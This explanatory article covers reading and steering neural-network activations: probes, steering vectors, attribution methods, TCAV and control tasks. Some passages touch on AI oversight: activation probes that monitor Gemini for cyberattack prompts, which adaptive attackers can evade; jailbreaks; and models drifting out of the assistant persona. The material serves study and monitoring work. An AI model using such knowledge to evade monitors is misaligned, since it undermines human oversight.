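# Reading and controlling the internal representations of neural networks

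## How a network's internal state is read and changed

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts using example data. Between input and output, the network computes further numbers, which make up its internal state. No programmer chose what these numbers stand for. Those of a language model would fill many pages with decimals if printed, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) fairly call them "opaque to a human reader" in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

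Some researchers try to find out what the numbers in a network's internal state encode. Others change those numbers while the network runs, to see what happens or to get a different output. Both groups are usually interested in a factor, meaning a property that can vary and whose value they want to know or set, such as the sentiment of a film review, the height of an object in a picture, or whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack.

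### Layers and activations

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear rule to each sum (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation.

Weights and activations are both large collections of numbers in a network. The weights are set by training and stay the same for every input. An activation exists only during one run of the network, called a forward pass, and generally differs from input to input. An activation made up of d numbers is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space, so distances and directions between activations are defined even when d is in the thousands.

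Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score gives a token a higher probability of coming next. To produce a paragraph, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this for each new token.

### The residual stream

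A transformer keeps a running vector for each token. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it, whereas a layer's output in the simplest networks replaces its input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the transformer's running total the residual stream.

Write h for the stream of one token. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. Each layer then makes two additions:

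h ← h + Attention(h, streams of the earlier tokens)

h ← h + MLP(h)

Attention moves information between tokens. After "The keys on the table", a good next word is "are", and attention can carry the plural from "keys" forward to the position where the model makes its prediction. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, a multiplication called the unembedding turns the stream at the last token into the vocabulary scores. Real models also rescale the stream at various points, which the two lines above leave out.

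*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model named Gaperon with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers for each token. Each layer adds two vectors to the stream, so the stream that reaches the unembedding is the sum of the embedding and 64 added vectors, or 65 in all. For a prompt of 500 tokens, the streams after each of the 32 layers contain about 65 million numbers in total.

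Researchers study the residual stream more than any other part of a transformer because it is the only channel between layers. Each layer adds its output to the stream, where later layers can read it. Elhage and colleagues note that this information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

### Reading and writing by a direction

A property such as sentiment is best sought as a direction, a vector in the space of activations that may involve many coordinates. The architecture gives little reason to expect a single coordinate to represent sentiment in, for example, a vector of 4,096 numbers. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches the residual stream to match, and get a model that behaves identically although its individual coordinates have all changed. Training does break this symmetry to some degree. *Privileged Bases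 in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that single coordinates have special significance in practice, probably because of the optimisation algorithm, but looking for directions is the more general approach.

To read a factor by a direction w, take the dot product of w with the activation h: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. With three dimensions instead of 4,096, let w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 5). Then

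w·h = 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 + 0×5 = 2.

This w has length 1, so the reading measures how far h extends along w. The 5 in the third place does not affect the reading.

One way to find the direction w is to take many activations with known labels, such as those from positive and negative reviews, and adjust w until the dot product separates them. Another is to subtract one average activation from another. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of truthfulness, where the direction is the average activation from several true statements minus the average from similar false ones.

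Writing works by addition. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the intervention replaces h with

h + αv

where v is a direction and the number α sets how hard to push. A negative α pushes the other way. The rest of the forward pass then runs as usual on the altered vector. Adding 3w to the example above gives (3.8, 3.4, 5), and the reading along w rises from 2 to 5. In general

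w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v),

so the effect of a write on a reading depends on the angle between the two directions. Where v is w itself, with length 1, the reading moves by exactly α. Where v is perpendicular to w, the product w·v is zero and the reading does not move at all, however large α is.

The network changes its own internal state in much the same way. Each neuron in an MLP computes a single number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). A researcher who adds αv adds one more term to a sum that already has many.

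The formula for w·(h + αv) holds only at the layer where the change is made. The change alters the input to every later layer, and those layers apply non-linear functions, so what they add to the stream changes too. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues in detail that after a push at layer q, the difference in the stream at a later layer is not v or any other simple function of v. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a push has the intended effect on the output. The broader assumption that directions correspond to the concepts a network works with is called the linear representation hypothesis. Hewitt (2026) warns against building on it in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

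### Why people read internal states

Monitoring is currently the most pressing reason to read a model's internal state. Developers can check a language model's answers and the reasoning that many models write out before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, no longer expects these checks to be enough, because as models grow more capable, more of their work takes place internally and never appears as text. Lindsey also gives a reason closer to debugging. When a model has done something unwanted, such as attacking a real computer system, investigators want to know what in its context led to the act, and the model's written account may not be enough to establish this.

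Researchers also study a network's internal state out of scientific curiosity and in the hope of extracting useful knowledge from it. A network that predicts biological data well may have learned regularities that no biologist has written down, and Goodfire considers extracting such knowledge one of the main uses of interpretability.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used probes, small models that predict a label from activations, to detect prompts that ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. A second language model can also screen every prompt, but if it is as capable as the first, it may double the computation. Gemini already computes the activations when it answers, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

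The simplest probe they describe uses little more than a single direction, w. It computes the dot product of w with each token's activation at one layer, averages the results and adds a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene instead of letting the answer go ahead.

Averaging token scores can hide an attack in a long prompt. Suppose that 20 tokens of a 2,000-token prompt describe an attack and score +4 each, while the harmless remainder scores −1 each. The average is −0.95, so a probe with its threshold at zero does not flag the prompt. One of the team's remedies transforms each activation with a small network, then uses the highest token score instead of the average. The best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Flash gave a lower error than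 the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. Varied training data and probe design both mattered, but neither helped much against attackers who adapt their prompts to evade the monitor. Google has nonetheless deployed probes of this kind in the public version of Gemini.

### Why people change them

Developers usually correct a model by training it further, which takes data and computing time. Training also changes the weights, so it can change behaviour on inputs the model already handled well. An intervention on activations does not change the weights. An operator can apply it only to selected conversations, adjust its strength, or remove it.

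Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a research post from January 2026, uses a single direction both to read a model's internal state and to change it. Chatbots normally answer in the character of a helpful assistant, but they can slip out of it, sometimes with bad results. The researchers prompted three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters, among them an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the average activation for the other characters from the average for the assistant, which gave the direction they call the Assistant Axis.

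Measuring a model's activations along this axis showed when the model was drifting away from the assistant end. In simulated conversations about code, the activations stayed near that end, but they moved steadily away when the user confided emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature. Models far from the assistant end were more likely to comply with harmful requests, though some of the characters the models adopted there still refused.

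A constant push towards the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful answers on a set of 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safeguards. But a constant push also acts on conversations that were already going well, and Anthropic notes that it risks making the model less capable. The researchers therefore tried activation capping. They measured the normal range of readings during ordinary assistant behaviour, and intervened only when a reading left that range. In the notation above, if v has length 1, the lowest normal reading is 2 and the current reading is 0.5, then adding 1.5v brings the reading back to 2. Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by roughly half and left scores on capability benchmarks intact.

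### Three questions, and a network small enough to check them on

A monitor for cyberattacks works as long as the activations carry the information, even if Gemini doesn't use it, but capping works only if changing the activations along the axis changes what the model writes. It is therefore useful to ask three separate questions about any factor.

The usual evidence that a network's activations encode a factor is a probe that can predict the factor from them. Showing that the network uses this information requires changing the activations and observing the output. This can be done by removing part of an activation (ablation) or replacing that part with its value from another input (patching). A factor is controllable if a stated kind of intervention can set it to chosen values under stated conditions.

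In a model with billions of weights the three are hard to tell apart, so it helps to have a network where anyone can do the sums. Let the factor c be either 0 or 1. The hidden state, which is the network's only activation, has three entries:

h1 = c, h2 = c, h3 = 0

and the output is

y = 3·h2 + 3·h3.

The output layer reads the hidden state along the direction (0, 3, 3), so y = 3×0 + 3×0 = 0 when c is 0, and y = 3×1 + 3×0 = 3 when c is 1.

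| c | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The entries h1 and h2 hold the same information, since either one gives the value of c exactly. The formula for y does not include h1, so h1 has no effect on the output. It includes h3 with the same weight as h2, but h3 is 0 on natural inputs, whatever the value of c.

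## Explaining an output and analysing a representation

The toy network returns y = 3 when c = 1, and a fair explanation of this output is that c was 1. If someone asks what h1 encodes, the answer is also c, but that answer describes an internal state rather than explaining an output.

A post-hoc explanation is an account, made after training, of why a network gave a particular output for a particular input. Representation analysis is the study of what a network's activations encode and how the network uses that information. Researchers usually do both after training, so the term "post-hoc" doesn't distinguish them. For example, Google DeepMind built its cyberattack probes after training Gemini, but the probes don't explain Gemini's answers.

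### How researchers use the words

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines an interpretation as a mapping from an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that people can make sense of, such as images or text. It defines an explanation as the collection of features of that domain that contributed to the decision on a given example. For the class "boat", an interpretation could be an artificial image adjusted until the network gives "boat" a very high score. An explanation could be a heatmap of one photograph that shows in red the pixels that most supported "boat". Montavon and colleagues aim for a functional understanding of the network and explicitly leave its internal representations aside.

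Other researchers apply the same words to internal states. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe an interpretation as a function from a model's vector space, which includes its activations, to a space of human concepts. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, study directions in activation space but use the word "explanations" in their title. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, reviews much of the same work and describes it as the study of whether and how a layer represents a concept. She contrasts it with heatmaps, which in her view give no insight into a network's internal encodings.

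It is therefore more useful to check whether a particular claim is about an output or an activation than to rely on the method's name. A plain-English description of an activation belongs to representation analysis, even if it reads like an explanation.

### Dividing an output among the inputs

Many post-hoc explanations give each input variable, such as a pixel, a number for its importance. The simplest method is gradient saliency. If f(x) is the network's score for a class, the saliency of input x_i is

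∂f/∂x_i,

the rate at which the score changes as x_i changes slightly. Some versions use the square or the absolute value. A saliency map displays these numbers as an image.

The function f = x1 AND x2 is 1 only if both inputs are 1. It can be written as the product x1·x2, which has derivatives. At the input (1, 1), both derivatives are 1, so they sum to 2 although the output is 1. At (0, 0), both are 0, although switching on both inputs would change the output. Montavon and colleagues point out that a gradient shows what would make an image more or less a car, not what makes it a car.

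Shapley values do divide up the output itself. They come from game theory, where they share out a payoff among players. The Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here v(S) is the output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and all others take a baseline value. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, use the same formula to share credit among concepts.

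For AND at (1, 1), with a baseline of 0, v is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Then

φ_1 = ½ × [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v({1,2}) − v({2})] = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½,

and by symmetry φ_2 is also one half. The result depends on the baseline. If the missing inputs are random bits instead of zeros, v(∅) is ¼, v({1}) and v({2}) are ½, and each input gets 3/8.

Integrated Gradients reaches the same half by calculus. It moves from a baseline x′ to the actual input x in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

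IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt.

For AND, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (t, t). The derivative with respect to x1 at each point is t, and its integral from 0 to 1 is ½. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, treats Integrated Gradients as the continuous counterpart of Shapley values. It reports that programs typically approximate the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

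At (1, 1) with a baseline of 0, OR has the same Shapley values as AND. Whichever input is added first turns OR on and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half. But if x1 switches off, AND falls to 0 and OR stays at 1, so the effect of switching off an input cannot be predicted from the Shapley values alone.

On the toy network, all three methods give c a value of 3 when c is 1 and the baseline is 0. This is correct because c is the only input and accounts for the whole output. But the value doesn't show whether h1 or h2 carries c to the output. A network that computed y = 3·h1 + 3·h3 would return the same y for each value of c, so c would get the same attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists implementation invariance among the axioms that Integrated Gradients satisfies, meaning that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, even if they differ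 internally.

We can avoid this problem by treating the hidden state as the input. The gradient of y with respect to (h1, h2, h3) is (0, 3, 3), and multiplying each entry by its activation at c = 1 gives (0, 3, 0), which attributes y to h2 alone. This uses the same arithmetic as an attribution method, but the result is a claim about the network's internal state.

### Tests with randomised networks

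A saliency map can look convincing even if it depends little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and checking whether its maps changed. They randomised Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, block by block from the output end to the input. At each stage they compared the new maps with the originals by eye, by rank correlation and by measures of image similarity. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

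Plain gradients changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, as they should. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were randomised, and multiplying its map by GradCAM's did not fix this.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many blocks, but the signs of the attributions lost their relation to the original almost at once. The team traces the surviving outline to the method's multiplication of the gradient by the input. Even if the gradient is random noise, its product with a picture of a bird still looks like a bird.

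In a second experiment they shuffled all the training labels and trained the networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

The tests can rule out a method for tasks such as debugging, where the explanation has to depend on what the network learned. Passing them does not show that a map is right, because a map may change with the weights and still misdescribe them. Failing is also less decisive than it first appeared, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the data. Both plain and guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Researchers still use the original test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies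 it to the maps of a new image classifier.

### What attribution cannot settle

The AND and OR example is a small case of a general problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's attribution depends only on that input's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that applies Shapley values to machine-learning models.

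Suppose a user wants to know whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. The user sees the attribution and chooses a hypothesis. Call the chance of correctly accepting one hypothesis the specificity and the chance of correctly accepting the other the sensitivity, each taken for the worst model in the class. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the model and flips a coin achieves equality, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

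A single input is enough to see why. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0, and compare two models:

- Model A computes f(x) = x.
- Model B computes f(x) = 3x up to x = ½, and f(x) = 2 − x from there on.

Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But a slightly larger x raises the output of A and lowers that of B. The full proof extends this to any local behaviour and any attribution value. It fixes the model's behaviour near x, then changes the model elsewhere until the attribution reaches the chosen value. This requires a continuous input, a baseline with some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, which ordinary neural networks are.

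A guarantee over all possible models may fail only because of models that training rarely produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They compared the attributions with how the output changed when they varied one input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images.

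They recommend running the model on altered inputs instead. About 20,000 runs would detect a classifier's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply. This takes a lot of computation, but it directly measures what the user wants to know.

A different limit applies to ranking inputs by importance across a whole dataset. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) used the proof checker Lean to prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. "Complete" here means that the method ranks every pair of inputs, and is unrelated to Bilodeau's sum. Training with different random seeds can give two equally good models, one relying more on income and the other on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking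 has to differ between the two models, so it can't be stable, because a stable ranking would be the same for both. A method can avoid this conflict only by declaring the two inputs tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties in the ranking. The average is a more stable summary of what the data support, but it does not describe any single model. In the toy network, h1 and h2 are perfectly collinear, so a retrained output layer might use h1 instead of h2. Averaging over many such networks would give h1 and h2 equal credit, although each network might use only one of them.

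### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) reaches the more radical conclusion that, for decisions such as bail and parole, people should stop explaining opaque models and build models that need no separate explanation. She mostly uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the original, and some of her premises depend on that meaning.

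She begins with the premise that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. If the imitation matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, users cannot tell which tenth of the explanations to distrust. This argument applies to imitations but not to every post-hoc explanation. For example, "Changing h1 does not change y" is exactly true of the toy network, even though it is far too incomplete to replace the network.

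Rudin's next premise, that an imitation can match the outputs while relying on different variables, is harder to answer. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that never uses race could produce the same pattern. Similarly, y = 3·h1 imitates the toy network perfectly on natural inputs, although the network uses h2. Representation analysis is just as open to this mistake, because being able to decode c from h1 does not show that the network uses h1.

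Rudin also objects that explanations leave out too much. She shows a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and the maps look essentially the same. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, make a similar point with a red sports car. The highlighted pixels do not show whether the classifier responded to the car, its colour or its sportiness. This is a strong objection to pixel maps but a weaker one to explanations in terms of concepts, which researchers developed partly to provide this missing information.

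Finally, she argues that people rarely need a black box. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain one. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators forbid a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least make its seller report how well interpretable models perform.

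Some replies to this premise predate Rudin's paper. Montavon and colleagues dispute that simpler models are more interpretable, because good techniques have helped explain very complex networks. Kim and colleagues point to the burden on users who already have a working model. Rudin grants that interpretable models can take much more effort to build, and she limits her claim about accuracy mainly to structured data with meaningful variables. For images, she expects designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. This is not a complete remedy, since Marconato and colleagues describe how information about one concept can leak into another in models built around human concepts.

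The argument is strong for bail scores, where the three rules exist and anyone can check them. It is much weaker for language models. Nobody has a short list of rules that can write a program or translate a letter, so the alternative to studying the opaque model is usually to do without a language model.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which uses an internal direction to explain outputs, so it belongs partly to each side of the distinction. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

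So far this is representation analysis. The explanation comes from a derivative. Write h for the activation that an image x produces at the chosen layer, and g for the function that the rest of the network computes from h to the zebra score. The sensitivity to the concept is

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [g(h + εv) − g(h)] / ε = ∇g(h)·v,

which is the effect of writing a very small amount of v into the activation, per unit of v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. Because any set of pictures yields some vector, the team repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discards concepts whose scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

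On two standard image classifiers, TCAV linked stripes to zebras and red to fire engines. It also linked the concept "female" to aprons, a bias that doesn't appear in the class labels. To test the method against a known answer, the researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. They varied how often the caption was correct, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely followed the results. Fifty people also looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and judged whether the image or the caption mattered more. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The comparison slightly favours TCAV, because it returns a number while people had to judge the maps by eye.

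*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) uses the two halves of the method to answer separate questions. The accuracy of the linear classifier indicates whether the network encodes the concept, and the sensitivity indicates whether the network uses it for its prediction. The two can be only loosely related. In the toy network, for a vector v = (v1, v2, v3), the reading on natural inputs is c(v1 + v2), while the sensitivity of y is 3·v2 + 3·v3.

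| v | Reading at c = 0 and c = 1 | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 and 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −1, 0) | 0 and 2 − 1 = 1 | −3 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 and 0 | 3 | 1 |

The first three vectors all read c perfectly, but their TCAV scores range from 0 to 1. Subtracting the average activation at c = 0 from the average at c = 1 gives (1, 1, 0), so this common recipe happens to give a sensible answer here. The vector (0, 0, 1) cannot read c but still gets the top score, because y would respond if h3 changed. *Best of both worlds* (2021) makes the general point that a large derivative shows how well the gradient lines up with the concept vector, not how much that direction contributed to the decision.

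A correlation in the data can also make TCAV's results misleading. Yeh and colleagues imagine a classifier that responds only to an animal's colour, in a dataset where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The vector for "cat" will then lie close to the vector for "white", so TCAV may indicate that being a cat affects the classifier's output. The desired measurement is the difference in output between having the concept present and absent with everything else fixed, which requires images in which someone has changed only the concept.

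Schnoor and colleagues also found a statistical fault. TCAV counts only the sign of the sensitivity, so if a concept has no real influence, a tiny estimation error decides whether an image counts as 1 or 0. More example pictures make the vector more stable, but the sign can still be random. They replace the 1 or 0 with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply it rises. With α = 1, a sensitivity of 0.01 counts as 0.504 instead of 1. They also advise using all the pictures to train one vector, instead of the usual practice of splitting them among many. This makes the score more reproducible but does not solve the earlier problem with the cats.

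### When the data determine a concept's direction

Some methods look for concept directions without human labels, so the directions they find may not correspond to anything real. Leemann and colleagues call a method identifiable if it provably recovers the factors that generated the data, up to their order and scale. A method can do this only if the factors exist as directions in the activation space.

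Recovery can fail when two independent factors, z1 and z2, both follow a standard normal distribution. Their rescaled sum and difference, (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2, are also independent and follow the same distribution. If z1 is height and z2 is brightness, the statistics of the activations give no basis for choosing height and brightness over two meaningless mixtures of them.

Leemann and colleagues carry over two classical results on when the underlying factors can be recovered. Principal component analysis recovers them if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions. Independent component analysis allows any distinct directions, but the factors must be fully independent and at most one may be normally distributed. Real factors are often correlated, as height and weight are. For these cases, the team uses the fact that a small change in one factor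 of an image, such as a bird's wing colour, often affects different pixels from a small change in another. If the network's encoder preserves this pattern, their methods can separate even correlated factors. In their experiments, the directions they found matched the true factors up to 29% better than those found by competing methods.

TCAV avoids part of the problem because the analyst specifies the concept by supplying labels. But those labels do not always determine a single direction. In the toy network, h1 and h2 are equal on every natural input, so labelled examples give no reason to choose (0, 1, 0) over (1, 0, 0) as the direction for c. To choose between them, the analyst would have to make h1 and h2 differ.

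## What can be decoded from an internal state

Either h1 or h2 is enough to read the value of c in the toy network. In a real network, nobody can tell by inspection which numbers carry a factor, so researchers train a probe to find a combination that predicts it.

### Linear probes

Training a probe leaves the network's own weights alone. For a factor c that is 0 or 1, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

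and p is the predicted probability that c is 1. Training picks the vector w and the constant b that minimise the cross-entropy over N labelled activations,

L(w, b) = −(1/N) Σ [ c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p) ],

which is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. For a numerical factor, such as the height of an object, the probe leaves out σ and minimises the average squared difference between w·h + b and the true value.

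The researcher then tests the probe on activations not used in training. This matters more than usual because each activation contains so many numbers. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can generally fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 examples, so a perfect score on a small training set is not evidence that the probe will work on new activations.

On the toy network, the reading w·h recovers c exactly for each of these vectors:

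- (1, 0, 0) gives h1 = c.
- (0, 1, 0) gives h2 = c.
- (½, ½, 0) gives ½c + ½c = c.

Any other vector whose first two entries add up to 1 works too, whatever its third entry, because h3 is always 0. The training procedure determines which of these vectors the probe learns. Many researchers add a penalty proportional to the squared length of w. The squared length is 1 for the first two vectors and ½ for the third, so the penalty favours (½, ½, 0), even though the network's output depends on c only through h2. All three probes are perfectly accurate, so accuracy can't show which entry the network uses to get c. Training separate probes on h1, h2 and h3 helps a little, since it shows that c can be decoded from either of the first two entries alone but not from the third.

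### Why a layer cannot add information

Probe accuracy often rises from one layer to the next, and it is tempting to conclude that the network has gained information about the factor. This is impossible. An activation h is a function of the input x, say h = f(x). If some reader g predicts c from h with 95% accuracy, then a reader that computes f(x) and applies g to the result predicts c from the raw input with the same accuracy. The best possible reader of the input is therefore at least as good as the best possible reader of any layer. In information theory this is the data-processing inequality,

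I(c; h) ≤ I(c; x),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

A layer can make a factor easier to read. For example, let the input be two bits, x1 and x2, and let c be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A layer passes on both bits and adds a neuron n = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1).

| x1 | x2 | n | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
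| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe on x1 and x2 alone can get at most three of the four rows right, but one on the layer's output can get all four, since c = x1 + x2 − 2n. The inputs already determined c, and the layer only put it into a form that a linear probe can decode.

"Decodable" means little unless we specify which kinds of decoder are allowed. If any decoder is allowed, a dog's breed is decodable from the raw pixels of a photograph, because an image classifier can do it.

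In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to name the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book written between 1700 and 1920, and the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen was more accurate when it saw written descriptions of its own activations, made by a method explained below, than when it saw the document itself. The activations came from the document, so the document must have held at least as much information, but Qwen was bad at extracting it by answering a question. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the documents alone.

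### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing on new data does not catch every kind of memorisation. Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech from a language model's activations. The word "dog" appears often in both the training and test sentences, nearly always as a noun. The probe could score well by memorising the labels of words like "dog", even if the activations encoded only which word was present.

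In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be 17. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

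If a linear probe scores 96% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels, while a larger probe scores 97% and 92%, their selectivities (the differences between the two scores) are 26 and 5 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but it can also learn almost any assignment of labels to words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that the activations encode grammar.

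Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and found that probes at their usual settings had far more capacity than they needed. For instance, cutting a probe's hidden layer from several hundred units to 10 reduced accuracy only slightly. Linear and bilinear probes were the most selective, even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the other probes for selectivity. (A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations through a matrix.) Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but probes on its second layer were considerably more selective, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

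The method detects only memorisation of recurring items, such as words, and a probe can fail in other ways. For example, if every hostile review in the training data is also long, a sentiment probe may detect length instead, and testing with random word labels will not reveal this.

### Linear or expressive probes

Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be. One reason to keep it linear is that the network's next step is also a set of weighted sums, so the next layer can easily use whatever a linear probe can read. Another is that a linear probe does very little computing of its own. In the table above, a probe with a hidden layer could predict c perfectly from x1 and x2, but only by computing n, so its success would reflect the probe more than the two bits.

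The opposing argument, in favor of non-linear probes, is that a network need not store each factor along a direction. The layers that follow are non-linear when taken together, so they can use information that a linear probe misses. Hewitt and Liang also found evidence for this view. Their most accurate probes for dependency edges, which link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically, were small non-linear networks. They concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of what ELMo encodes about sentence structure, and that a non-linear probe is sometimes the right choice if one controls its selectivity.

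Much of the disagreement over how expressive a probe should be goes away once its purpose is clear. Google DeepMind's monitor for cyberattacks only has to classify new prompts correctly, so an expressive probe is fine. To show that a network has already computed a factor, a simple probe is better because it is unlikely to have computed the factor itself. To show that a factor is missing, a powerful probe has to fail despite plenty of training data, since a linear probe may fail just because the factor is encoded nonlinearly.

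### Comparing whole representations

A probe needs labels for a particular factor, but another family of methods compares two sets of activations as wholes, without labels. The sets may come from different layers or networks, or one may be recordings from a brain.

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares two networks using the same list of inputs. For every pair of inputs, one measures the distance between their activations in each network. The similarity score is the correlation between the two lists of distances. The networks can have layers of different sizes because the method compares distances rather than matching individual neurons.

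Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, produces a score between 0 and 1. In its linear form, let X and Y be tables with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's average. Then

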